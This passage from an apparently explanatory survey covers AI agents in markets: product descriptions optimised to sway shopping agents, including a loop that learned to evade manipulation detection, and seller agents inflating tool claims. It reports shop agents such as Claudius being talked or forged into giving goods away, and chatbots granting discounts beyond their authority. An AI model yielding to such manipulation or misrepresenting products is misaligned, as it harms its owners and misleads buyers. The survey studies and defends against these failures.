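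The method is not yet reliable. In two of the eight original training runs the agents still became greedy, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed. The method also depends on repeated dealings, because an agent that buys one used bicycle from a stranger has no later chance to retaliate. It therefore suits dealings with long-term suppliers better than one-off sales.

### Opponents that keep learning

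One advantage of a frozen agent is that opponents can't change its habits by playing against it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied opponents that keep learning. Two copies of a 2-billion-parameter model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earns the most in a round by betraying a partner who cooperates. One copy updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The other, called the shaper, updated once for every five of the first copy's updates and was rewarded for its total earnings over that period. The shaper could therefore learn which of its moves led the first copy to develop habits that benefited the shaper.

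Two ordinary learners ended up betraying each other and earned 1 point per round each. Against an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10. The shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. The opponent would have earned more by always betraying, but its own learning had moved it away from that strategy.

A company that retrains its buying agent on records of past negotiations could be vulnerable to something similar, since a regular supplier would influence what the agent learns. However, the experiment was much simpler than such negotiations, because the players could only choose between two one-letter moves and never exchanged messages or prices.

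## Product descriptions optimised for shopping agents

The trained negotiators in the previous section needed thousands of practice negotiations. Optimising a product description for shopping agents takes far less effort. A seller can rewrite the description, ask a language model to rank the product against its rivals, and keep the new wording if the product moves up. The seller doesn't have to answer the agent's messages or guess its budget, and can use the same description for every customer.

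A higher rank doesn't show that the buyer lost out, because the new text may be more useful. If a bicycle's listing now mentions its working brakes, a buyer who needs brakes gains, and the change is an honest improvement. If the listing only sounds more appealing than that of an identical bicycle at the same price, the sale moves to another seller but the buyer loses nothing, which is persuasion. If the listing promises brakes that the bicycle lacks, the buyer pays for something it would have refused, which is deception. Rank and sales can rise in all three cases, and most of the studies measure only rank or sales.

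### An expensive coffee machine

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) asked Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to recommend an affordable coffee machine from a list of ten invented ones. One machine cost $199 and almost never appeared in the recommendations. After they added text optimised against Llama-2 to its listing, it usually came first. In the example printed in the paper, Llama-2 placed it above a $59 machine and described both as relatively inexpensive.

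The added text was gibberish to a human reader, and its effect depended heavily on the order of the product list used to optimise it. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the text raised the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 trials and made no difference in nearly all the rest. For an $89 machine that usually came second, the text lowered its rank on shuffled lists about as often as it raised it. Optimising the text on many shuffled lists made it more reliable for both machines.

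So the first texts were tailored to one list as well as one model. Kumar and Lakkaraju did not test them on any other model. They also measured rank, not purchases, and they concede that customers looking for a cheap machine might not buy one for $199 even if it came first.

### What shopping agents reward

Later work uses ordinary prose and first tests what the agents respond to. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock shopping page with eight Amazon products of one kind, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent saw a screenshot and chose one product for a typical person.

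The researchers made 500 versions of the shopping page for each of eight kinds of product. They shuffled the products' positions, randomly changed prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added labels ("Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a warning that few were left). This separates each feature's effect on an agent's choices from the effect of the product's underlying quality.

They summarised the choices with a standard statistical model. Each product *j* has a score *U*(*j*), and the agent picks it with probability

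exp(*U*(*j*)) / [exp(*U*(1)) + … + exp(*U*(8))].

The score falls with the logarithm of the price, so any other advantage can be expressed as the price increase that would cancel it. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row rather than the bottom row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the weight on the logarithm of the price is 1.623. A product in the top row could therefore cost exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1, times as much and still sell as often as it would in the bottom row. The table applies the same calculation to the other published weights.

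| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

The largest figures are probably extrapolations, since Allouah and colleagues kept their random price changes small enough not to transform the market. But the models clearly favoured different positions on the page. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. All three slightly penalised sponsored products. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a page.

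Preferences also changed between versions of the same model. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and many purchases moved to different products. A seller who had tested listings on the preview would have got at least the effect of row position backwards.

Newer models still have such preferences. In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and again report that the effect of position differs between models. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position influenced the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning. More reasoning may therefore protect a buyer from a badly ordered page, as it did from steering on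 simulated shopping sites.

### One rewrite

Sellers control their product descriptions, though they can't give themselves an "Overall Pick" label. Allouah and colleagues recorded what each agent bought in 200 trials, then randomly chose one of the eight products, excluding any that never sold. They gave a second model, acting for that product's seller, the page and every product's market share, and asked it to suggest a better description without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the new description and the same page layouts.

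Rewriting a product's description raised its market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In 18 of the 24 combinations of product type and buyer, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other six, the product gained between 9 and 24 points. If the averages give each product type equal weight, these six account for nearly all of the overall gain. A single rewrite therefore offers a chance of a large gain rather than a reliable advantage, and a seller that tested ten versions and kept the best would probably do better.

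The experiment involved only limited rehearsal, because the seller's model saw the buyer's past choices but never tried out a draft. It also tested each description on the same buyer whose choices the seller's model had just seen, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with a different buyer.

It also doesn't show whether buyers gained or lost, because the products differ and there is no single best choice. A description that wins 20 points of market share may have pointed out a real merit. A separate test in the same paper, without any manipulation, measured clear mistakes by using products that were identical except that one was cheaper. With a discount of 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. These mistakes cost the buyer very little, but they mean that an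 honest seller can't count on a small price cut to win back a sale that a rival has taken with better wording.

### Improving the instructions in a loop

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) studied repeated practice on a much larger scale. (GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, or rewriting content so that AI search tools give it more prominence.) They adapted 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. One request is for a toaster that won't throw the toast on the floor, and the shopper would pay $100 only for one noticeably better than a $25 model.

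In each test, a language model ranked the ten listings, another model rewrote one of them, and the first model ranked them again. The score is the number of places the rewritten product gained. The rewriting model did not have access to the customer's request, since a real seller has to write one description for all customers.

What the loop improves is the instructions to the rewriter, so that one result can serve any number of products. It works as follows:

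1. GPT-4.1 rewrites 100 listings under the current instructions.
2. Four ranking models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) rank each new listing against its rivals.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the results of this and all earlier rounds and revises the instructions, trying to help with the ranker that responded worst without losing ground with the one that responded best.

After 20 rounds, Bagga and colleagues kept the version that did best on a separate set of requests. They ran the loop from fifteen starting points, including instructions to sound authoritative, use technical terms, add questions and answers, and write like an advertisement. They also included a request for a short story as one of the fifteen because they expected it to fail. They used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only to test the results, not in the loop itself.

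The table averages the published results over all fifteen starting points. A negative number means that the product ranked lower with the rewritten text than with the original.

| Ranking model | Part of the loop? | Original instructions | Optimised instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | −0.88 | −0.15 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | −0.72 | +0.08 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | −0.34 | +0.37 | 0.71 |
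| GPT-5 | No | −0.79 | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | −1.05 | −0.14 | 0.90 |

The whole gain carried over to unseen rankers under the transfer test from the background section. It averaged 0.75 places with the three known rankers in the table and 0.80 with the two unseen ones, whereas the trained haggler in the previous section lost part of its lead when it met a new seller. The result for Claude is stronger evidence of transfer than the result for GPT-5, because GPT-5 comes from the same company as GPT-4.1.

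But most of the gain that carried over came from fixing bad instructions. About three-quarters of the total gain came from four starting instructions, which were to write the listing as a short story, write it as an advertisement, use foreign expressions, or cut it to a single sentence. Even after optimisation, the average rewritten product ranked almost exactly where it had with its original Amazon text. The best of the fifteen optimised instructions gained about 0.3 places out of ten.

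As in the bargaining tournaments, switching to a better model without any practice helped more than this amount of practice with GPT-4.1. When Bagga and colleagues gave GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 a single sentence asking for a description that a language model would rank higher, the product rose almost 0.6 places on average. The same sentence produced no gain with GPT-4.1 and made the ranking worse with GPT-4o-mini. The practice loop might achieve more if a stronger model than GPT-4.1 rewrote the descriptions.

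### Fifteen starting points and one style

The fifteen original instructions had almost nothing in common except a rule to keep to the facts. Bagga and colleagues scored the optimised versions for ten features and found that they had become very similar. Most now told the rewriter to aim for a high search ranking, use words customers would probably use, and arrange the details for quick scanning. They also kept the rule about facts.

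This convergence suggests that the ranking models share a preference. If each model had only its own flaws, searches that began in different places would probably have ended with different tricks. Sellers can exploit a shared preference across many models whenever they can satisfy it without offering a better product, and a seller who has read how the trick works can use it without testing it first.

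But the searches might have converged for two other reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote every revision, so the common style may partly reflect how it tends to write listings. The loop was also designed to find instructions that worked on four rankers together, which would have excluded any trick that worked on only one. The gains with GPT-5 and Claude are better evidence of a shared preference than the similarity of the instructions is.

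The preference may also be sensible. A listing that plainly mentions a toaster's wide slots helps a buyer who wants them, whether an agent or a person reads it. Three volunteers compared 100 rewritten listings with the originals and rated the rewrites 91 out of 100 on average for faithfulness, with no rating below 77. Longer descriptions didn't do noticeably better, so length alone doesn't explain the rankers' preference.

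Whether an optimised description helps the buyer depends on what rival listings leave out. If two toasters both have wide slots but only one listing mentions them, that listing will win even when the other toaster is cheaper or better made. If both listings mention the slots, neither seller gains an advantage from them and the buyer can compare the toasters properly. Bagga and colleagues rewrote one listing at a time and measured only its rank, and they note that a higher rank does not show that the customer benefits.

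### Instructions to watch for manipulation

Bagga and colleagues also told the ranking models to rank descriptions lower if they looked manipulative and to list them as questionable. This worked fairly well against the fourteen kinds of crude manipulation they tried, which included invented reviews, fake awards and hidden commands. Descriptions using the kinds that the models flagged most often also tended to fall furthest in the ranking. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attempts, while the other three models flagged fewer.

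They then ran the loop to make descriptions rank high without being flagged. It started from three manipulative styles and one ordinary one, and needed only six revisions. On average, the share of flagged descriptions fell by 60 percentage points and the products rose 2.2 places. Descriptions full of superlatives were all flagged at first, but by the end fewer than 8% were flagged by any ranker. With GPT-5 as the ranker, these descriptions initially lowered products by 4.1 places, but after revision they raised them by 0.5.

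The optimised text evaded the instruction, but mostly because it was no longer manipulative. In the final prompts, the rewriter was told to be neutral and trustworthy and to avoid exaggeration. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with the instruction in place as a simple defence, a product rises because its description has really improved.

That claim goes further than the evidence, because a ranking model receives only the text. It can detect boasting, but it cannot tell a false measurement stated in a neutral tone, such as the width of a toaster's slots, from a true one. The volunteers' check for faithfulness offers some reassurance, but it covered only one set of instructions from the main experiment, where the rewriter was not rewarded for avoiding detection.

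*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a stronger defence, in a study of web documents rather than product listings. For each question, a search tool had ten documents, one of them rewritten using one of seven published methods. A small ranking model passed five of the documents to a large model, which wrote an answer with citations. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer used the rewritten document as a source.

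With no defence, this happened in an average of 50.3% of cases across five large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A fixed warning about manipulated sources reduced the average only slightly, to 47.0%. The warning reduced GPT-5.5's rate more, from 45.5% to 36.4%, but also led it to use the honest documents much less.

Li and colleagues' own defence, GEO Defender, reduced the average to 6.2%. They built both parts of it from only 36 examples. They retrained the small ranking model to rank rewritten documents lower, and they gave the large model written rules about which sources to trust. Another model had written these rules by comparing successes with failures. The defence also worked against four rewriting methods not used to build it, though less evenly against two of them.

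The rules transferred well between models. When Li and colleagues wrote them for one large model and used them with another, attacks succeeded in 4.1% to 9.1% of cases, sometimes less often than with the second model's own rules. However, this tested only half the defence, because the retrained ranking model stayed in place throughout. With GPT-5.5, that ranking model alone had reduced the attack success rate from 45.5% to 10.1%.

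It is also doubtful how much harm the defence prevented. The rewritten documents kept the facts of the originals, and an answer might well have cited a document even if it hadn't been rewritten, so the 50.3% includes citations that the rewriting didn't cause. GPT-5.5 rated answer quality almost the same with and without the defence, which suggests that the rewritten documents hadn't made the answers much worse. Such a defence might harm honest sellers who use a rewriting tool to tidy up their descriptions as much as it harms dishonest ones.

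### What inflated claims cost the buyer

Researchers can tell whether buyers lose only if they know what each product is worth to the buyer. Lei and colleagues knew this because they had invented the goods, and each fake in their market cost its buyer $4. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss with real products. These came from an online store of data tools that other programs pay to use, such as tools that fetch the price or rating of an item on Amazon.

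Tang and colleagues set up two markets, one with ten tools for Amazon data and one with ten for Instagram data. They tested every tool on its market's 360 questions, which covered 12 pieces of information about each of 30 products or accounts, and recorded which questions it could answer. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), which chose a tool for each question using only the tools' descriptions. All the tools cost the same.

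Each tool also had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw a sample of its own tool's real output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often. The sellers could not practise beforehand, but they could learn from buyers' choices during the experiment.

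With all five seller models, the tool descriptions came to claim more, including information that the tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this toolflation. With four of the models, it did buyers little harm. The share of questions that buyers got answered never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level, and in 11 of 16 markets it ended higher. The descriptions had become less accurate, but they also listed more of what each tool could do, which helped buyers choose between the good tools.

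Some sellers still lost a lot of business. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the Amazon descriptions, the most capable tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 21%. Nearly all of the choices it lost went to other tools that could also answer the questions. Judged by their effect on buyers, the descriptions were persuasion, even though some of their claims were false.

Gemini 3.8 Flash went much further, and about half the claims in its descriptions did not appear in the sample output the seller was shown. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all ten tools' descriptions looked much the same. Buyers then chose whichever tool was listed first for 61–79% of the questions. On Amazon, the share of questions answered fell from 88–89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 74–80% to 40%.

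The sellers harmed both buyers about equally, so they had not found a quirk of one model. The descriptions no longer differed, so no buyer could have reliably picked the right tool from them. E-GEO's one-at-a-time rewriting could not have revealed this danger, because a shared style does no harm while the descriptions still give different facts for each product.

The market left out things that would protect a real buyer, such as ratings, sellers' names and the chance to avoid a tool that had failed before, so the losses are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary shop. Tang and colleagues suggest that a store could accompany each seller's description with the store's own records of what the tool returns.

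Changing the sellers' instructions also worked. In a shorter rerun on Amazon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made the inflation mild. But the vendor writes those instructions, and a vendor with a poor tool has little reason to include that sentence.

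## Agents trading real goods and money

Most of the experiments so far did not involve delivering real goods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two projects in which agents traded things that people took home. In one, agents haggled with each other on behalf of the company's employees. In the other, an agent ran a small office shop, and its customers spent months trying to take advantage of it.

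### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market among 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents took turns on Slack to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and the employees could not step in.

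Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, totaling just over $4,000, and participants then met to exchange the goods.

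One of the items was a broken folding bicycle. The buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, announced in its first post that it had up to $100 for a bike. The seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer offered $55, and the seller proposed splitting the difference at $65. Both agents ran on Opus. Sellers in Zhu and colleagues' simulation used leaked budgets to ask for more, but the Opus seller didn't. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got $38.

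### What the stronger model was worth

In the two mixed markets, each person was randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, while their goods and instructions stayed the same. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published p-values.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.9 to 3.3 |
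| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The average person took part in between five and six deals per market, so two more is a large gain. But Opus users may have won some of those deals from Haiku users who wanted the same things. The real market, where everyone had Opus, had 186 deals. The other three markets, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged about 199. Giving everyone the better model therefore doesn't seem to have increased trade.

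Opus's advantage was 12% to 13% of the mean price of $20.05, whether it was buying or selling. That is in the same range as the losses of weak sellers in Zhu and colleagues' tournament. The difference of $2.68 is more than a fifth of the median price of $12, but the mean is the better comparison for an average effect. A narrower comparison, of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, gives a difference of $3.64.

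Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so the two groups were probably buying different things. The estimates in the table cover only items that sold, and Anthropic warns that Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining better.

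Nobody had practised against Haiku, and the experiment did not instruct Opus agents to look for weaker opponents. Haiku's users got worse prices only because the model bargaining for them was less capable or the one bargaining against them was more capable.

We can't tell from this market how large the gap would be among strangers. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and one told Claude that it was important to seem nice and "not a haggler". They were selling things they wanted to get rid of and buying with money Anthropic had given them. A seller who lied about an item would have had to hand it over in person. Both models also came from one company, and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial, so the results provide little evidence about prompt injection or fraud.

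Prices also don't reflect whether an agent chose the right item to buy. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had, which could easily cost more than weak haggling over several other items.

### Losses that went unnoticed

Anthropic asked participants to rank their results in all four markets before revealing which market was real. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.22 points higher on a 7-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

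The survey is too small to establish Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. A split of 17 to 11 could occur if people had no preference, but also if three-quarters of them preferred Opus. The fairness averages could also hide unfair deals. If one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, the ratings of a Haiku user who overpaid for one item and sold another for too little would average out near the middle.

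Still, few people were likely to have noticed that Haiku got them worse prices. A Haiku user lost about $2.50 a deal, or perhaps $12 over the whole market, and each person's four sets of results also differed in what the agents had bought and sold. Participants could compare outcomes in the survey, which made the loss easier to notice than it would normally be. In one mixed market, for example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price up to $65. In the other, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Outside an experiment, an owner using Haiku would have seen only the $35 sale.

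An agent that accepts a bad price is unlikely to report it as one. GPT-4o buyers in Takenami and colleagues' experiments, and the agents in the MIT competition, expressed about as much satisfaction with bad prices as with good ones. To find out whether an agent bargains well, its owner would have to compare its prices with those of other agents or with market prices.

### Instructions to haggle hard

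Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively, then compared their results with everyone else's. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. Those that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for the higher asking prices, the difference was about $1 and no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference well within what chance could explain.

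Anthropic infers that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. For buyers, the data are too imprecise to support this. The range around the $0.56 estimate runs from a saving of about $3.40 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so an aggressive prompt could have saved a buyer as much as Opus did. For sellers, adjusting for the asking price may remove part of the effect being measured. A high asking price can mean that the item is valuable, but it is also an aggressive seller's main tool, and anchoring experiments suggest that it works.

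People also chose their own instructions, so owners who gave aggressive instructions may have differed in other ways from those who gave friendly ones. And a remark in a short interview is a weak test of prompting, whereas the prompts that did well in the MIT competition came from people who had rehearsed with them for days.

### A shop that customers could talk down

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent whose customers wanted to exploit it. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Its prompt included instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

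Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, which others then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

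Other losses required no manipulation. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost, because it had quoted prices without checking what it would have to pay. It also failed to accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. The shop's total loss is therefore larger than the amount its customers deliberately extracted.

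By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that customers at each site usually made several attempts a day to fool the agents, and that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. In one case, a customer asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 for credit to spend later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer ordered a thousand of these and paid the $1,000 bill out of the new credit, which left almost $49,000 to spend without the customer having used any money of their own.

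The same agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped offset the constant requests for favours.

Some customers also exploited the software around the model. Slack passed the agent only users' display names, so these customers made a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to approve every purchase, and no order went through. As with the Cybertruck, the agent agreed to a ruinous deal but the company did not have to pay for it, whereas bad agreements in the simulated markets were final.

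### Newer models and added controls

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop did much better with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But the model was only one of many changes. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, check prices with a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. To deal with the mistake behind the metal cubes, its prompt made it look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but Anthropic counts it among the most effective changes.

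Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the whole price of a sale rather than part of it. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager was probably open to many of the same appeals as the shopkeeper. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour.

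The fall in discounts doesn't measure the agents' resistance to manipulation very well because, according to Anthropic, employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below their market value. One proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January delivery, which both agents welcomed until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic had added no special defences, and attributes much of the trouble to training that makes models eager to help.

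### Journalists as customers

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) is a first-hand account of the next three weeks. The first version of the AI agent ran on Sonnet 3.7 and firmly refused unsuitable orders while only a handful of people were using it, but it became less resistant after almost 70 journalists joined the Slack channel.

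Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. The agent then announced two hours of free goods. Another journalist, Rob Barry, told it that it had broken a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. The business's debt peaked at more than $1,000.

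The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as its manager, and for a while it refused requests for lower prices. Long then posted forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making sales. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated and appeared to be an attempt at fraud. Seymour told it to demand confirmation from people named as board members. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

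The newer model detected the fraud, but the system gave in anyway. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the agent may have lost track of its goals as messages filled its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A counterparty can exploit that weakness in any agent that keeps a long conversation in memory by continuing to send messages. The Wall Street Journal also reports Anthropic's statement that this model had fewer safeguards than the models the company offers to ordinary users.

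An agent did better in a shorter trial in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that about 25 editors and reporters at the magazine Fortune tried to make Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference, fail. One editor had Claude forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and said a request was officially approved. Vendo rejected it, along with requests for firearms and marijuana.

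This suggests some progress against forged documents, but the test was easier than the newspaper's. Much of Vendo's test consisted of requests for forbidden goods, which even the first Claudius had refused, and it did not include three weeks of bargaining over prices. Dozens of simultaneous requests still overwhelmed Vendo, which recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. A counterparty could deliberately cause such losses by sending a lot of requests.

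### Whether trial and error made customers better

Customers of these shops could practise only on the live agent, and they risked little by failing. They seem to have adapted. Anthropic's employees changed their tricks when the old ones stopped working, and Long returned to the second version with forged papers instead of a story about the Soviet Union.

But nobody recorded how many attempts each person made or what each attempt gained, so we can't tell whether individual customers improved. The large number of attempts could explain much of their success. If each journalist's first idea had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 70 would succeed would be about 75%. That one success could benefit everyone, since a price of zero applied to the whole newsroom.

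Practicing on a live agent also adds to what the agent reads. Long succeeded after 140 messages, and the earlier ones were part of the model's input by then, so the same final message might have failed in a new conversation. Someone who rehearsed on a private copy could restart after every failure and then use only the successful approach on the real agent. Anthropic's employees had the model and knew it well, so they were well placed to do this, but the two Project Vend reports mention no such preparation.

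### Company chatbots in 2026

Published cases of outsiders deliberately talking a company's own agent out of money are rare. The clearest from 2026 comes from a small British business, whose owner asked for legal advice on Reddit in February. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* and the news site dev.ua both retell the post. The business's website had a chatbot that answered customers' questions and had no authority to give discounts. A customer spent an hour with it and got a 25% discount, then bargained it up to 80%, along with an invented coupon code. According to the owner, the customer had first got the chatbot to demonstrate its skill with percentages on a theoretical order.

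The checkout system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The customer had used the same gradual persuasion that worked on Claudius, which is some evidence that the weakness also exists outside Anthropic's offices. But this is one anonymous account from one side of a dispute, and the attempt failed because ordinary software checked the code.

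Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto to buy back a 2021 car and, without any trickery, got an offer of $27,162.79 in Canadian dollars from "Quinn", which he did not know was a chatbot. The offer was exactly what he still owed on the car loan. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reports that the dealership valued the car at closer to $20,000 and at first refused to pay, but honoured the offer after CBC News got in touch.

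The dealership's sales manager, whom The Drive also quotes, said the chatbot had mistaken the debt for the price the dealership was willing to pay. Both sides have given accounts, so the case is well documented, but it shows an error rather than exploitation. It does suggest an easy attack, since a chatbot that makes this mistake might also make it with a figure the customer has inflated. The dealership now lets only human employees present such offers.

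Hinojosa cites a 2024 ruling by a Canadian tribunal that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. Hinojosa argues that companies should be bound by a chatbot's promise when a customer reasonably relies on it. A customer who spent an hour persuading a chatbot to raise a discount to 80% would find it harder to claim that their reliance was reasonable.

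A cryptocurrency transfer may be impossible to cancel. In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde answered a stranger's plea for money on social media by sending 52.4 million of its tokens, 5% of the total supply. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) puts their paper value at $250,000 to $450,000 and the amount they sold for at about $40,000. The bot had meant to give about $310. Its creator attributes the error to a crash, after which the bot had lost its record of the conversation and misjudged how much it held. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) also classes the transfer as a malfunction. The plea can explain the intended gift, but the stranger could hardly have planned the accident that made it so much larger.
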